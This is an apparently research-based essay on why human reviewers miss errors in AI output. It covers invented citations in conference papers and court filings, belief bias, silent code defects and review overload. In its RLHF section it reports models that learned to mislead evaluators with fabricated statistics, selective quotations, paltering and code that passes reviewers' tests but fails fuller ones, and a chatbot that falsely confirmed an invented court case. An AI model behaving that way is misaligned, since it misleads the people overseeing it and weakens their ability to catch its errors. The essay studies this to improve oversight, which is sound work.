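The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) states that reviewers for its 2026 conference identified many non-existent references and that the organisers rejected those submissions. A final check of the accepted papers then found more than 100 others that cited non-existent works, and the organisers rejected those too. The problem had been growing for some time. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found at least one hallucinated reference in nearly 300 papers from three of the field's main conferences in 2024 and 2025, and half of those papers came from the most recent conference.

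In ACL's final check, software flagged suspicious citations and human experts confirmed that the works did not exist. GPTZero worked the same way. People could evidently judge a citation once it had been pointed out, so ordinary review probably fails when reviewers decide which references to look up, or whether to look up any. Heavy workloads might be the reason, but reviewers might also trust the authors or think that checking references isn't their job. The counts don't show which explanation is right, because no one measured the reviewers' cognitive load in any of these cases or recorded which citations they had looked up.

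### Invented cases in court filings

Opposing lawyers have a strong reason to check a court filing, because they gain if a cited case turns out not to exist. In 2023, a lawyer in *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York lawsuit against an airline, wrote a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented, and a colleague signed and filed it. The airline's lawyers looked for the decisions and could not find them. The lawyer who wrote the brief had tried to check one of the cases by asking ChatGPT whether it was real, and ChatGPT answered that it was. The court fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

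This case falls between a citation that nobody checked and one that a competent check missed. Unlike the manager, who has no doubts about page 4, the lawyer who wrote the brief had a doubt, but he raised it with ChatGPT, which had made the error. His choice can be explained without a shortage of time or an overloaded memory, because searching a legal database takes little longer than asking a chatbot. He later said he had not known that ChatGPT could make cases up.

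Counts of court cases also measure something different from counts of papers. The audits of conference papers searched for every citation, including those no reviewer had questioned. Courts mostly learn of an invented case when an opponent or a judge looks it up, so their records consist largely of fabrications that somebody caught. A rising number of court sanctions could therefore mean more fabrication, more checking, or both.

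## Invalid reasoning in generated arguments

All flowers need water. Roses need water. Therefore, roses are flowers.

The argument "All flowers need water; roses need water; therefore roses are flowers" is invalid, even though each statement in it is true. The premises don't establish that roses are flowers, because things that aren't flowers, such as horses, also need water. The flaw is easier to see in an argument with the same form and an obviously false conclusion: "All fruits can be eaten; hamburgers can be eaten; therefore hamburgers are fruit."

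Suppose a generated report states that all understaffed wards lose nurses, that ward 6 is losing nurses, and that ward 6 is therefore understaffed. As with the rota argument, looking up the facts won't expose the flaw. A hospital manager who already knows that ward 6 is short of staff has little reason to object. The harm may come later, when someone applies the same reasoning to a ward that is losing nurses because of a bad supervisor.

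### From three lines to ten steps

To see what is wrong with the roses argument, a reader has to relate three groups: flowers, things that need water, and roses. She then has to imagine a case in which both premises are true and the conclusion is false, such as a world where roses are a kind of cabbage. To do this, she must set aside her knowledge that roses are flowers. Most people can hold three groups in working memory, so the hard part is probably ignoring what she knows.

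In a longer argument, a reviewer also has to check every step and know which earlier statements it uses. Suppose a model writes a derivation with two premises and ten steps, each combining two earlier statements, and step 4 is invalid. Steps 5 to 10 may all follow from the statements before them, in which case a reviewer who checks only those steps will find nothing wrong. If the model labels each step with the statements it uses, she has ten small checks to do, one at a time. Without labels, she first has to work out where each step comes from. Step 1 can come only from the two premises, but step 10 could come from any of 55 pairs of earlier statements, and there are 220 candidate pairs across all ten steps. In practice, many steps use the line just above, which shortens the search.

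A low criterion for flagging errors also leads to more false alarms in long derivations. The unhurried manager caught 80% of false claims and wrongly flagged 10% of true ones. If she judged each step of the derivation equally well and independently, she would have an 80% chance of catching the bad step, but a 61% chance of flagging at least one of the nine sound ones. To reduce that 61% to 10%, she would need a criterion so strict that she caught the bad step only 44% of the time. Her sensitivity is the same in both cases, so a stricter criterion could explain some missed errors in long arguments without any overload.

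### Judging an argument by its conclusion

Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable instead of whether it follows. Psychologists usually study it with syllogisms, arguments with two premises and a conclusion. In conflict problems, such as the roses argument, belief and logic point to different answers. Another example is "All mammals can walk. Whales are mammals. Therefore, whales can walk", which is valid but has an unbelievable conclusion. In no-conflict problems, such as the one about hamburgers, belief and logic agree.

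De Neys and Dieussaert (2005), in *Individual Differences in Rational Thinking Time*, gave such problems to Belgian psychology students with no time limit. The 194 students in the analysis solved 65% of the conflict problems and 89% of the no-conflict problems, and spent about 13 seconds on either kind. Students who scored higher on a working memory test solved more of the conflict problems (a correlation of 0.24) but no more of the no-conflict problems (0.01).

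Students with high memory scores spent about two seconds longer on conflict problems they got wrong than on no-conflict problems they got right. They may have noticed that something was off but failed to work out what. Students with low scores spent no extra time on the problems they got wrong.

Correlations like these cannot show that a shortage of time or memory causes the mistakes, so other researchers imposed such a shortage. In 2005, Evans and Curtis-Holmes compared people who judged syllogisms under ordinary conditions with people who had to answer within ten seconds. The deadline substantially increased belief bias and reduced the number of logically correct decisions. Ten seconds is not a severe limit for three lines of text, since the Belgian students took about 13, although the problems may have differed in difficulty.

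In *Dual Processing in Reasoning*, De Neys (2006) varied memory load instead of time. He gave 308 students eight syllogisms, four with a conflict and four without. Before each problem, one group saw a complicated pattern of four dots in a three-by-three grid for less than a second, and had to reproduce it after answering. A second group had an easy pattern of three dots in a row, and a third had no dots to remember.

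Load did not affect performance on the no-conflict problems, but performance on the conflict problems fell steadily as the load grew. Compared with students who had no dots to remember, those with the complicated pattern did 13% worse if their working memory scores were high, 16% worse if they were medium and 22% worse if they were low. The differences between these three drops could be due to chance.

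The no-conflict problems were just as wordy, so the dots cannot simply have stopped students from understanding the text. Load seems to have made it harder for them to resist a believable wrong answer. If the same holds for reviewers, an overloaded manager would still reject bad reasoning for an absurd conclusion, but would be more likely to let it through when she already accepts the conclusion.

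That inference has one gap, because De Neys combined two kinds of problem in his scores. Two of the four conflict problems were invalid arguments with believable conclusions, like the roses argument, and accepting one of these is a miss. The other two were valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions, like the whales argument, and rejecting one of these is a false alarm. The combined scores don't show how much of the drop came from each kind of error.

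Belief bias could also reflect a change in the criterion, with people demanding less of conclusions they like, as Dube, Rotello and Heit proposed in 2010. Trippas, Handley and Verde tested the idea with signal detection methods in *The SDT model of belief bias* and found that believability affected accuracy for complex syllogisms but not for simple ones. Telling a reviewer to be harder on conclusions she agrees with might therefore be enough for simple arguments, but with complex ones belief seems to damage her ability to tell valid arguments from invalid ones.

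Working memory may matter less than these results suggest. Robison and Unsworth (2017), in *Individual differences in working memory capacity and resistance to belief bias*, found that people with greater capacity were no less prone to belief bias. This finding weakens the case for choosing reviewers by their memory scores, but it doesn't directly contradict the dot experiment, since load can hurt everyone by a similar amount whatever their capacity.

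### Fast intuitions about logic

Two sets of experiments suggest that a common explanation of belief bias is too simple. According to that explanation, a believable answer comes to mind at once and slow, effortful reasoning then has to correct it, so cognitive load and deadlines do harm by preventing the correction.

*Logic, Beliefs, and Instruction* (2011), by Handley, Newstead and Trippas, reports five experiments in which people judged some conclusions by whether they followed logically and others by whether they were believable. The validity of a conclusion affected judgements of believability more than its believability affected judgements of validity. If belief were automatic and logic slow, validity should hardly have affected judgements of believability. In some of the experiments, people also took longer to judge believability than validity.

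In *Fast logic?*, Bago and De Neys (2017) asked people to answer each problem twice, first with whatever came to mind and then with as much time as they liked. The four experiments had about 100 participants each. One only instructed participants to give their first answer quickly. Another gave them three seconds for it, about the time people needed just to read the question and click. A third had them remember a dot pattern while giving the first answer. The last combined the deadline with a dot pattern they had to remember until they had given their final answer.

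| First answer → final answer | Share of conflict syllogisms |
|---|---|
| Right → right | 42% |
| Wrong → wrong | 48% |
| Wrong → right | 6% |
| Right → wrong | 4% |

People who ended up with the right answer had given it immediately 88% of the time. The deadline didn't make immediate right answers rarer. They were slightly more common with the dots, which is hard to reconcile with the 2006 experiment.

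One possible reason is that all the participants were told to give their first thought, so there was little careful reasoning for the dots to disrupt. But final answers were no worse under load either. Another possible reason is that Bago and De Neys discarded trials where people missed the deadline or forgot the pattern, which were about a sixth of the trials in the experiment that used both a deadline and a pattern. These may well have been the trials where people were most overloaded.

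Some people can sense at once that a short argument doesn't follow, and they may still be able to under load. But even with unlimited time, people got about half of the conflict syllogisms wrong, and they changed their answers on only about one in ten. Extra time helps a reviewer only if something prompts her to use it. A manager who finds the ward 6 argument convincing at first may find it just as convincing when she rereads it.

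The intuitions also concern short arguments, most of them in familiar forms. They are weak evidence that a reviewer would sense that step 4 of a ten-step derivation is invalid, particularly if she has to find the relevant premises first.

### Arguments trained to win approval

A psychologist had also written each argument in these experiments to make its logic plain to anyone who attended to it, not to persuade. Many language models, by contrast, are trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's answers, and developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict those ratings. They then train the first model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

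Training a model on human approval can reward smoother wrong answers if the raters are in a hurry. Suppose hurried raters approve 95% of correct answers, 65% of wrong answers with a smooth argument and 30% of wrong answers with a clumsy one. A model that makes its clumsy wrong answers smooth raises their approval by 35 percentage points. Making those answers correct as well adds only 30 more, and may be much harder. If raters had time to check and approved only 10% of wrong answers, however smooth, nearly all of the gain would come from being correct.

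In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training makes errors harder for people to catch. They used two models that are now old and small, with about seven billion parameters each. One answered questions about long passages by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. The other wrote Python programs to solve assigned problems.

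The researchers hired 35 experienced readers, including teachers and editors, to judge answers to the reading questions, and ten students with Python experience to judge the programs. Readers had three minutes for each answer and could consult the passage. Programmers had ten minutes and could run the code on tests they wrote themselves. Both groups earned more for correct judgements, and neither knew whether an answer came from before or after the training. In each task, the evaluators judged answers to 250 questions.

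Training raised approval by 6 to 14 percentage points while barely improving correctness. Wen and colleagues also counted how often evaluators accepted a wrong answer, using only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. They call an accepted wrong answer a false positive, meaning that the reviewer missed an error.

| Task | Wrong answers accepted, before → after | All judgements mistaken, before → after |
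|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model built from judgements of similar answers | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, reward model built from general chatbot ratings | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The paper's abstract reports rises of 24.1% and 18.3%, which are the percentage-point differences in the first and last rows. When the AI had been trained with the first reward model, readers choosing between two options were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than the 50% expected from random guessing.

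The evaluators made a similar effort in both conditions. Readers used their full three minutes in each, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's code (558 seconds versus 540) and wrote slightly more tests for it. Most evaluators in each setting made more mistakes after the model's training, so the result did not come from a few gullible people.

Before training, the reading model's arguments often contained obvious contradictions. One began by defending option A and ended by defending option B. After training, the arguments for wrong answers defended the same answer throughout, used fabricated statistics or selective quotations, and contained subtler mistakes about cause and effect. Evaluators could no longer rely on finding an obvious contradiction and had to compare the argument with the passage, which takes longer.

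Training changed the programs in a similar way. Evaluators in a pilot wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers imitated this checking by rewarding the model for any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. The trained model's faulty programs often passed all the tests that evaluators wrote, usually three to five. Its code was also harder to read, with fewer separate functions and more tangled logic, and it contained fewer of the errors that evaluators looked for first. In one case, a program passed all of an evaluator's tests but failed almost three-quarters of the full set. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed more of the full set, but its fault was easy to find.

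Overload may have contributed to these misses, but the experiment can't show how much. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or very roughly 3,700 words. Reading one in three minutes would require a speed of more than 1,200 words a minute, several times the normal rate, so evaluators must have skimmed or searched. Wen and colleagues assumed, but did not measure, that cognitive overload is one reason people take shortcuts. Because the time limits were the same before and after training, the rise in misses reflects the change in the model's output. The 41% of wrong answers that evaluators accepted before training could reflect time pressure, difficult questions or trust.

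Giving some evaluators an hour would have helped to separate these causes. If the trained model's answers fooled these evaluators no more often than the untrained model's did, the training would have made answers more misleading only to people short of time. If the gap remained, the answers would mislead even people with time to check.

### A dispute about the training

In December 2025, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argued in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* that flaws in the training had produced much of the effect. While trying to build on the experiment, they noticed that their trained models each chose one letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

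The cause was in the code. During training, it cut the passages so short that 86–88% of the questions couldn't be answered from what remained, and the reward model didn't see the passages at all. The model being trained usually couldn't find the right answer, and the reward model couldn't recognise one, so training could only make the arguments sound more convincing.

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training for the middle row of the table, using a newer model and giving both models the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, while in the original it stayed at about 50%. They did not repeat the human evaluation or the other two settings. The code for the programming experiment also cut off about a third of the problems and limited the length of solutions, which may have encouraged dense programs. But the critics would be somewhat surprised if that explained most of the programming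 result.

The original researchers replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique. They said that truncation is common outside the richest laboratories, and that they had withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who cannot check a long text in limited time. That is reasonable to study, but a rater with three minutes and the passage can still look something up. The reward model never received the passage, so the training resembled supervision by someone with no access to the evidence.

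The critique weakens the claim that ordinary training makes models more misleading, but it leaves the human results mostly intact. People with the passage in front of them accepted far more of the trained model's wrong answers, and spent at least as long on them, whatever made its arguments smoother. Chandna and colleagues also accept that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead.

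*Machine Bullshit* (2025) provides some separate evidence of this incentive. It reports that RLHF raised the share of responses that evaluators gave a perfect rating to more than 80%. In a marketplace test, RLHF also increased empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering, which is misleading someone with literally true statements. These results describe the wording of the responses, not how many errors a reviewer would miss. Paltering would be a particular problem for a manager who checks claims one at a time, because each claim would pass.

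### When an explanation makes a wrong answer more convincing

The readers in Wen and colleagues' experiment always saw an argument along with the answer, so it's unclear how much the argument itself contributed. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) varied whether readers saw an argument. They asked 308 American adults eight yes-or-no or either-or questions each, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Each question came with a response, which the researchers had prepared in advance with ChatGPT and Perplexity but attributed to an AI called "Theta". Half of the responses were right.

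Some responses gave only an answer. Others added an explanation of up to 180 words, links to three sources, or both. Participants could open the links but were asked not to search the web. In the table, disagreeing with the AI counts as flagging its answer. The last two columns are approximate because they are calculated from the average rates.

| Response included | Agreed when AI was right | Agreed when AI was wrong | Sensitivity (d′) | Criterion |
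|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 | 0.61 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 | 0.86 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 | 0.79 |

A negative sensitivity means wrong answers looked more plausible than right ones. The researchers deliberately chose questions that most people in a pilot got wrong, so this result is weak evidence about AI answers in general.

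Explanations made people agree more with both right and wrong answers, which mainly shows up as a higher criterion. Sources improved sensitivity because they made people agree more with right answers and less with wrong ones. Adding an explanation to the sources undid most of that reduction, raising agreement with wrong answers from 68.2% to 76.9%.

Sources helped, although 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link. When the AI was wrong, people who opened one answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but didn't open them. Participants chose whether to click, so some of that gap may be because more careful people did. Kim and colleagues did not manipulate or measure cognitive load. Participants spent only about a minute or a minute and a half on each question, but the results don't show whether they were overloaded or just satisfied with the answer.

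Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions. In one, the AI answered "yes" to the question about Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which makes Brazil's share about half. Participants agreed with the AI 69.7% of the time when its explanation was inconsistent and 83.3% of the time when it was consistent. The researchers did not plant the contradictions, which occurred in only three questions, so other differences between the questions may partly explain the gap.

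A drop of nearly 14 points suggests that some people noticed the contradictions, but about seven in ten still accepted an answer that the explanation contradicted. They did so even though each explanation was a single paragraph and spotting the Brazil contradiction took only one division.

These results seem to conflict with those from the law school test questions described earlier, where seeing the AI's explanation helped people correct its wrong answers. The type of question may explain the difference. A law school reasoning question contains the information needed to answer it, so readers can check each step of an explanation against the text, whereas an explanation of an unfamiliar fact mostly adds more unfamiliar facts. If this is right, reviewers who work through a written-out argument are more likely to catch logical errors than fabricated facts.

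A derivation with sound steps can still start from a false premise. In a smaller study by Kim and colleagues, 16 people answered questions with ChatGPT while thinking aloud. One question was how many grains of rice would be on the last square of a Go board if the first square held one grain and each later square held double the one before. ChatGPT assumed the wrong board size, an error that rechecking the doubling would not have revealed. One participant accepted its answer at first and found the mistake only after checking the sources.

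## Defects in generated code

Suppose a gym asks an AI agent to write a program that calculates what each member owes. The program should add up approved charges, subtract refunds and ignore cancelled charges. The agent's version ignores both cancelled charges and refunds. The code is tidy and runs without errors, and it gives the right total for every member who has never had a refund.

To catch the fault, a programmer reviewing the code has to work out what it is meant to do. She can't tell from the code alone, because skipping a transaction is right for a cancellation and wrong for a refund, and the code looks the same in both cases. She also has to trace some transactions through the program and keep track of the total, which uses working memory unless she runs the code instead. Either way, she won't learn how it handles refunds unless she thinks to try one.

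| Member's transactions | Correct total | Total from the faulty program |
|---|---|---|
| Charge of $60 | $60 | $60 |
| Charge of $60, cancelled charge of $25 | $60 | $60 |
| Charge of $60, refund of $60 | $0 | $60 |

A smaller refund would also expose the fault if the programmer worked out the right total herself. A refund equal to the charge makes the fault obvious, because the member should then owe nothing.

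Faults like this are silent defects, which means the code passes the available tests and shows no outward sign of a problem. Passing the tests still makes a fault less likely. Suppose 200 of an agent's 1,000 programs are faulty, and the tests catch 140 of them without rejecting any correct ones. Of the 860 programs that pass, 60 are faulty, so a pass lowers the chance of a fault from 20% to about 7%. But running the same tests again won't help the reviewer find those 60. Tests she writes herself may miss them too, as often happened in Wen and colleagues' experiment. Tidy code is weaker evidence of correctness than passing the tests, since models write neatly whether or not the logic is right.

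### Checks that could not find the fault

In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues gave the billing task and five others to 36 people who knew at least basic Python. Participants had a coding agent write each program. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had a silent defect in two, and had a blatant defect in the other two. Each blatant defect made the tests fail, and a comment pointed out the problem.

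Participants had to get each program past a set of hidden tests before handing it in. They were told in the instructions that these tests covered only basic functionality. They could also read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and ask the agent questions.

They fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had usable results, or 39%. The rate varied enormously between tasks.

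| Task | Silent defect | Case that exposes it | Fixed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing | Ignores refunds | A charge and an equal refund | 9 of 12 |
| Class tags | Treats capital and small letters as different when sorting | "HIIT" and "hiit" | 6 of 12 |
| Waiting list | Keeps a member's first listed request, not the earliest | An earlier request further down the list | 5 of 11 |
| Equipment status | Keeps a machine's first listed reading, not the latest | Readings out of order | 4 of 12 |
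| Attendance | Drops members from their second class | A member who attends two classes | 3 of 12 |
| Room bookings | Merges back-to-back classes into one | A class that starts just as another ends | 1 of 12 |

The room-booking defect came from a "less than or equal to" sign where the program needed "less than". Only one person fixed it, yet participants' confidence that their room-booking program met the requirements averaged 4.08 out of 5, compared with 4.50 for billing, where most people succeeded. Of the 43 failures with a confidence rating, 34 (79%) had a rating of 4 or 5.

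Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't. This difference doesn't show that slower checking finds more defects, because the longer times include repairing the defect. Participants also spent longer on room bookings (8.7 minutes) than on billing (6.1), but their results were no better.

The researchers also traced how far each attempt got.

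| Stage reached | Cases (of 71) |
|---|---|
| Some check beyond the required tests | 65 |
| A check of a risk relevant to the task | 40 |
| Evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
| Participant recognised the defect | 30 |
| Participant fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects without this kind of targeted check, at least one of them by reading the code.

Nearly everyone did some extra checking, but in 23 cases they made only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" its work, which would not necessarily expose the billing defect. In five cases, participants tested a sensible risk unrelated to the defect, as a programmer might by trying a cancelled charge. In another five, they produced output that exposed the defect but didn't see what it meant. One participant described relying on the supplied tests and the pre-merge check: "when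 both passed, I assumed the solution was correct". Another noticed that the supplied example "did not test case-insensitive behavior", tried it, and found the fault in the class tags.

Of the 43 failures, 29 occurred before the participant had made any relevant check. Overload could have caused some of these, since thinking up an unusual case takes effort, but the experimenters did not manipulate load. Participants filled in the NASA-TLX after every task, but the paper reports no results from it. Heart and breathing measurements from a watch did not distinguish successes from failures. The share of silent defects fixed rose with skill, from 17% for beginners to 39% for intermediate programmers and 57% for advanced programmers, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers.

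Halfway through, the researchers showed participants how their first three programs had performed. Participants fixed 51% of silent defects in the second round, up from 28% in the first. They made extra checks about as often (92% in the first round and 91% in the second) but recognised the defect in 54% of cases, up from 31%. Practice with the tasks may explain some of this. Even so, participants probably weren't at the limit of their capacity at the start, since they nearly doubled their success within one session.

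### After a visible failure

Overall, seeing a blatant defect didn't seem to make participants warier of the agent's later programs, as they fixed silent defects about equally often before and after it. But they fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) when these came in the task right after the blatant one, and 1 of 11 (9%) when a task with correct code came in between.

Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that a visible failure briefly renews people's scrutiny and that one success is enough to end it. This would fit the experience of someone they had interviewed earlier, who said that discovering an invented article in an AI's answer "snapped me out of it". If they are right, reviewers of good models would often check code with less scrutiny, because they see many correct programs between failures.

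The evidence is thin, however. The 9% figure comes from only six people. If their success rate had matched the overall 39%, they would have fixed at most one of the 11 defects about 3% of the time, and more often if each person's results tend to be similar. The two groups also had different mixes of tasks, and success rates ranged from 8% to 75% across tasks. But the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for each task's difficulty, and they had expected the warning to work best on the next task. They call the result suggestive and want larger studies that vary the timing of the warning.

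### Judging a single line

Some researchers hope to make review easier by having programmers check something shorter than the program. One option is an assertion, a line of code that raises an error if the program's result doesn't meet a stated condition. Models can generate assertions too, but a reviewer then has to judge whether the assertions are right.

In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) tested how well 86 Python programmers could judge whether assertions written by older OpenAI models were correct. Two-thirds of the programmers were professional developers. Each judged ten assertions, some correct and some not, alongside a short function and a description of what it should do.

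One function returned the items that two lists have in common, in order and without repeats. The incorrect assertion compared its result with a list of every item in the first list that also appeared in the second, including repeats. For the lists 1, 1, 2 and 1, 4, the function should return a single 1, but the assertion would reject this because it compares it with 1, 1. To notice the error, a programmer has to think of a list with a repeated item. Only 10% of those who saw this assertion recognised that it was wrong.

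Across all the functions, programmers recognised 74% of correct assertions and 49% of incorrect ones. In signal detection terms, with incorrect assertions as the signal, their sensitivity was about 0.6 and their criterion was about 0.3, which means they leaned towards accepting assertions. With the same sensitivity and no lean, they would catch about 62% of the errors but would also reject 38% of the correct assertions, up from 26%. Their confidence averaged about 4 on a scale from 0 to 5, whether they were right or wrong.

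Programmers took an average of 123 seconds when they recognised an incorrect assertion and 97 seconds when they accepted one. They had nothing to repair, so repairs can't explain the extra time as they might in *Looks Fine to Me*. But suspecting a fault may have made them take longer, rather than the other way round. In a follow-up, ten other programmers thought aloud while judging assertions. In 14 of the 29 cases where they called an assertion wrong, they first suspected a fault and then worked through an example to confirm it.

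The follow-up also suggests why some faults are much harder to see. Many programmers compared the assertion with the description, requirement by requirement, which works well if a requirement is missing. In the main experiment, 75% of the programmers caught an incorrect assertion that failed to check that the inputs were whole numbers. This method works badly for the two lists, because every requirement seems to be there. A similar difference may have made the billing defect easier to find than the room-booking one, since the billing task mentioned refunds and a programmer could look for the line that dealt with them.

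Comments explaining the assertions brought no overall improvement. Programmers took about 20 seconds longer with an accurate comment than with none, and were not reliably more accurate. When a comment left out part of what the assertion required, programmers were less accurate than with an accurate comment and more confident than with no comment.

Kaufman and colleagues did not manipulate cognitive load, and they tried to prevent fatigue by limiting each person to ten assertions, because pilot participants had begun to lose attention after that. Incorrect assertions were slightly more complex than correct ones, but this did not explain the difference in accuracy. So programmers can miss half of the errors even when the program is short and they have not spent a full day reviewing. Running even a single line in one's head may take a lot of working memory.

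### Longer looks at code labelled as AI-written

Programmers might miss defects because they read an AI's code less carefully than a colleague's. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) used an eye tracker to look for such a difference. They asked 32 software practitioners from 20 organisations to review four Python files of about 77 lines each. People had written all of the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as the work of a fictional AI tool. Some participants saw a given passage with the label and others saw it without, so any difference in how the two groups read it came from the label.

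Participants looked at labelled passages for longer. The label added about 5 seconds to a six-line passage that would otherwise have taken 15 seconds, and about 15 seconds (60%) to a 25-line passage. It made little difference for very short or simple passages.

The researchers also measured how far participants' eyes jumped between resting points. Short jumps usually go with close, line-by-line reading, and long ones with skimming. The label did not change the length of the jumps, and Khojah and colleagues conclude that reviewers took longer without being more thorough. That may be too harsh, because a programmer who reads a passage twice in the same way doubles her time without changing her average jump. Most people would call the second reading extra scrutiny.

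Some of the extra time may also come from the label, which included the prompt that had supposedly produced the code. Fourteen participants used the prompt in their review. Some of them looked back and forth between prompt and code to recover the intent and see whether the tool had followed it. Participants who trusted AI more tended to look for poor style, while those who trusted it less tended to look for faulty logic. One of the less trusting participants thought that AI-written code might pass the automatic checks "but still be logically wrong".

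The researchers did not manipulate cognitive load or count how many people found the faults planted in the files. The experiment is evidence against the idea that programmers only glance over AI-written code, at least when they have four files to review and an eye tracker on the desk. It can't show whether looking longer helped them catch more defects.

### More code for each reviewer

Code reviewers face a growing queue of changes. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) describes a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, of whom 325 answered every question. The survey was published by LeadDev, which runs events and a website for engineering leaders. Half of the respondents said that developers were submitting at least 25% more changes since adopting AI tools, 67% said that the changes had become larger, and 45% said that the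 capacity to review code was the biggest bottleneck in software delivery.

Only 26% of respondents were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. Although 82% said developers still manually reviewed most or all AI-generated code, 58% said they understood the code's intent but not every detail. Another 11% said they mostly checked that the code ran and passed its tests, which would let every silent defect through.

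CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey and has an interest in the finding that human reviewers can't keep up. The survey collected opinions and did not measure cognitive load or missed defects. Respondents doubted their understanding of AI-generated code in general, while the programmers in the experiments were confident about particular pieces of it. People may know that they tend to miss things but be unable to tell when it is happening.

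Murphy-Hill (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, reports 24 interviews and 2,590 survey responses from a large software company. Writing code with AI had increased the burden on reviewers, partly because changes were larger and more numerous and partly because some authors took too little responsibility for them. Developers who used AI to help with reviewing had no less difficulty keeping up. The tools may still help, since developers with the longest review queues may be the most likely to try them.

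*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) draws on work records from 718 firms rather than opinions. After firms adopted coding agents, reviews took longer, more code updates needed revision, and reviewers wrote more comments. Reviewers may have been catching more problems because there were more to catch, but these measures don't show how many they missed.

### Do busier reviewers let more defects through?

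The most detailed evidence comes from a software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 code changes that the company's developers submitted between January 2024 and April 2026. Compared with early 2025, the volume of changes more than tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many changes to review.

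| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Changes that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Changes on which a human reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Changes that an AI tool reviewed | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three changes a month while approving roughly twice as many without comment. Reviewers seem to have done a fixed amount of careful reviewing and approved the rest with less scrutiny, though approval without comment doesn't prove that nobody read the code. He and colleagues measured workload as the number of changes per reviewer, but did not measure how much attention or memory the work demanded.

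The share of changes that undid earlier ones fell slightly, whereas it should have risen if lighter review had let many more defects through. In the two weeks after merging an AI-written change, developers were also no more likely to submit a bug fix to the same project than a new feature. Both findings are evidence against a sudden collapse in quality.

The number of changes undone within two weeks is weak evidence that human reviewers missed nothing. AI tools were reviewing most changes by the end of the study and may have caught some of what people missed. Developers also undo a change only after someone notices that it is wrong, and a billing program could overcharge members for months before anyone complained. He and colleagues estimate that by April 2026, AI use was associated with a 2.6-fold rise in each developer's bug fixes, compared with a 1.8-fold rise in changes of all kinds,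 but they couldn't tell whether the additional fixes dealt with old defects or new ones.

Human review is similarly thin in public projects. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that most AI-generated changes in a large collection from the code-hosting site GitHub received no review, and that AI agents dominated the reviews that did take place. Some defects in these projects may therefore go undetected because no person reviewed the code, rather than because a reviewer was overloaded.

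Reviewsaur's *The State of Code Review 2026* (2026) examined 77,949 merged changes and found that 62% of approvals contained no words. Changes of more than 1,000 lines received about a quarter as much attention per line as mid-sized ones. Reviewsaur sells a tool that quizzes reviewers on the code they approve, so its figures call for the same caution as the LeadDev survey's. But the drop in attention fits Rahman and colleagues' finding that reviewers comment less on each file when a change contains more files.

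None of these records connects a reviewer's workload on a given day with the defects she let through. One reason may be that few organisations track defects that reach users. Only 22% of respondents to the LeadDev survey said theirs did. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) calls for researchers to follow AI-written changes after merging and link what happened during review to later defects. Researchers would also need a way to find unreported defects, for example by having fresh reviewers with plenty of time re-examine a random sample of approved changes. Otherwise they would miss most of the silent defects.

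## Telling overload apart from overtrust, missing knowledge and deliberate skipping

The hospital manager approves the staffing report with the invented citation still on page 4. She may have been overloaded, meaning to look the article up but forgetting as she worked through the rota argument. She may have trusted the model too much to suspect that it had invented a source. She may not have known which journals publish nursing research or how to search them. Or she may have thought about checking and decided that one citation wasn't worth two minutes.

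The approved report looks the same whatever caused the reviewer to miss the error. Asking her may not reveal the cause either, since the students in the Java experiment reacted more slowly with AI help but didn't rate the work as more demanding. A better test is to change her circumstances and see whether she still misses errors of this kind.

| Why she missed the error | She gets more time | She knows the subject better | A miss costs her more | She learns that the AI errs more often |
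|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overload | Fewer misses | Fewer misses, because familiar material takes less working memory | Little change if she is at her limit | Little change, or more misses if she now tries to check more |
| Overtrust | Little change, because she sees no reason to check | Little change, unless she now spots the error at sight | Little change if she is sure the AI is right | Fewer misses |
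| Missing knowledge | Little change, unless she can look things up | Fewer misses | Little change | More flags, on true and false claims alike |
| Check not worth its cost | Fewer misses if lack of time made checking costly | Fewer misses if she can check faster | Fewer misses | Fewer misses |

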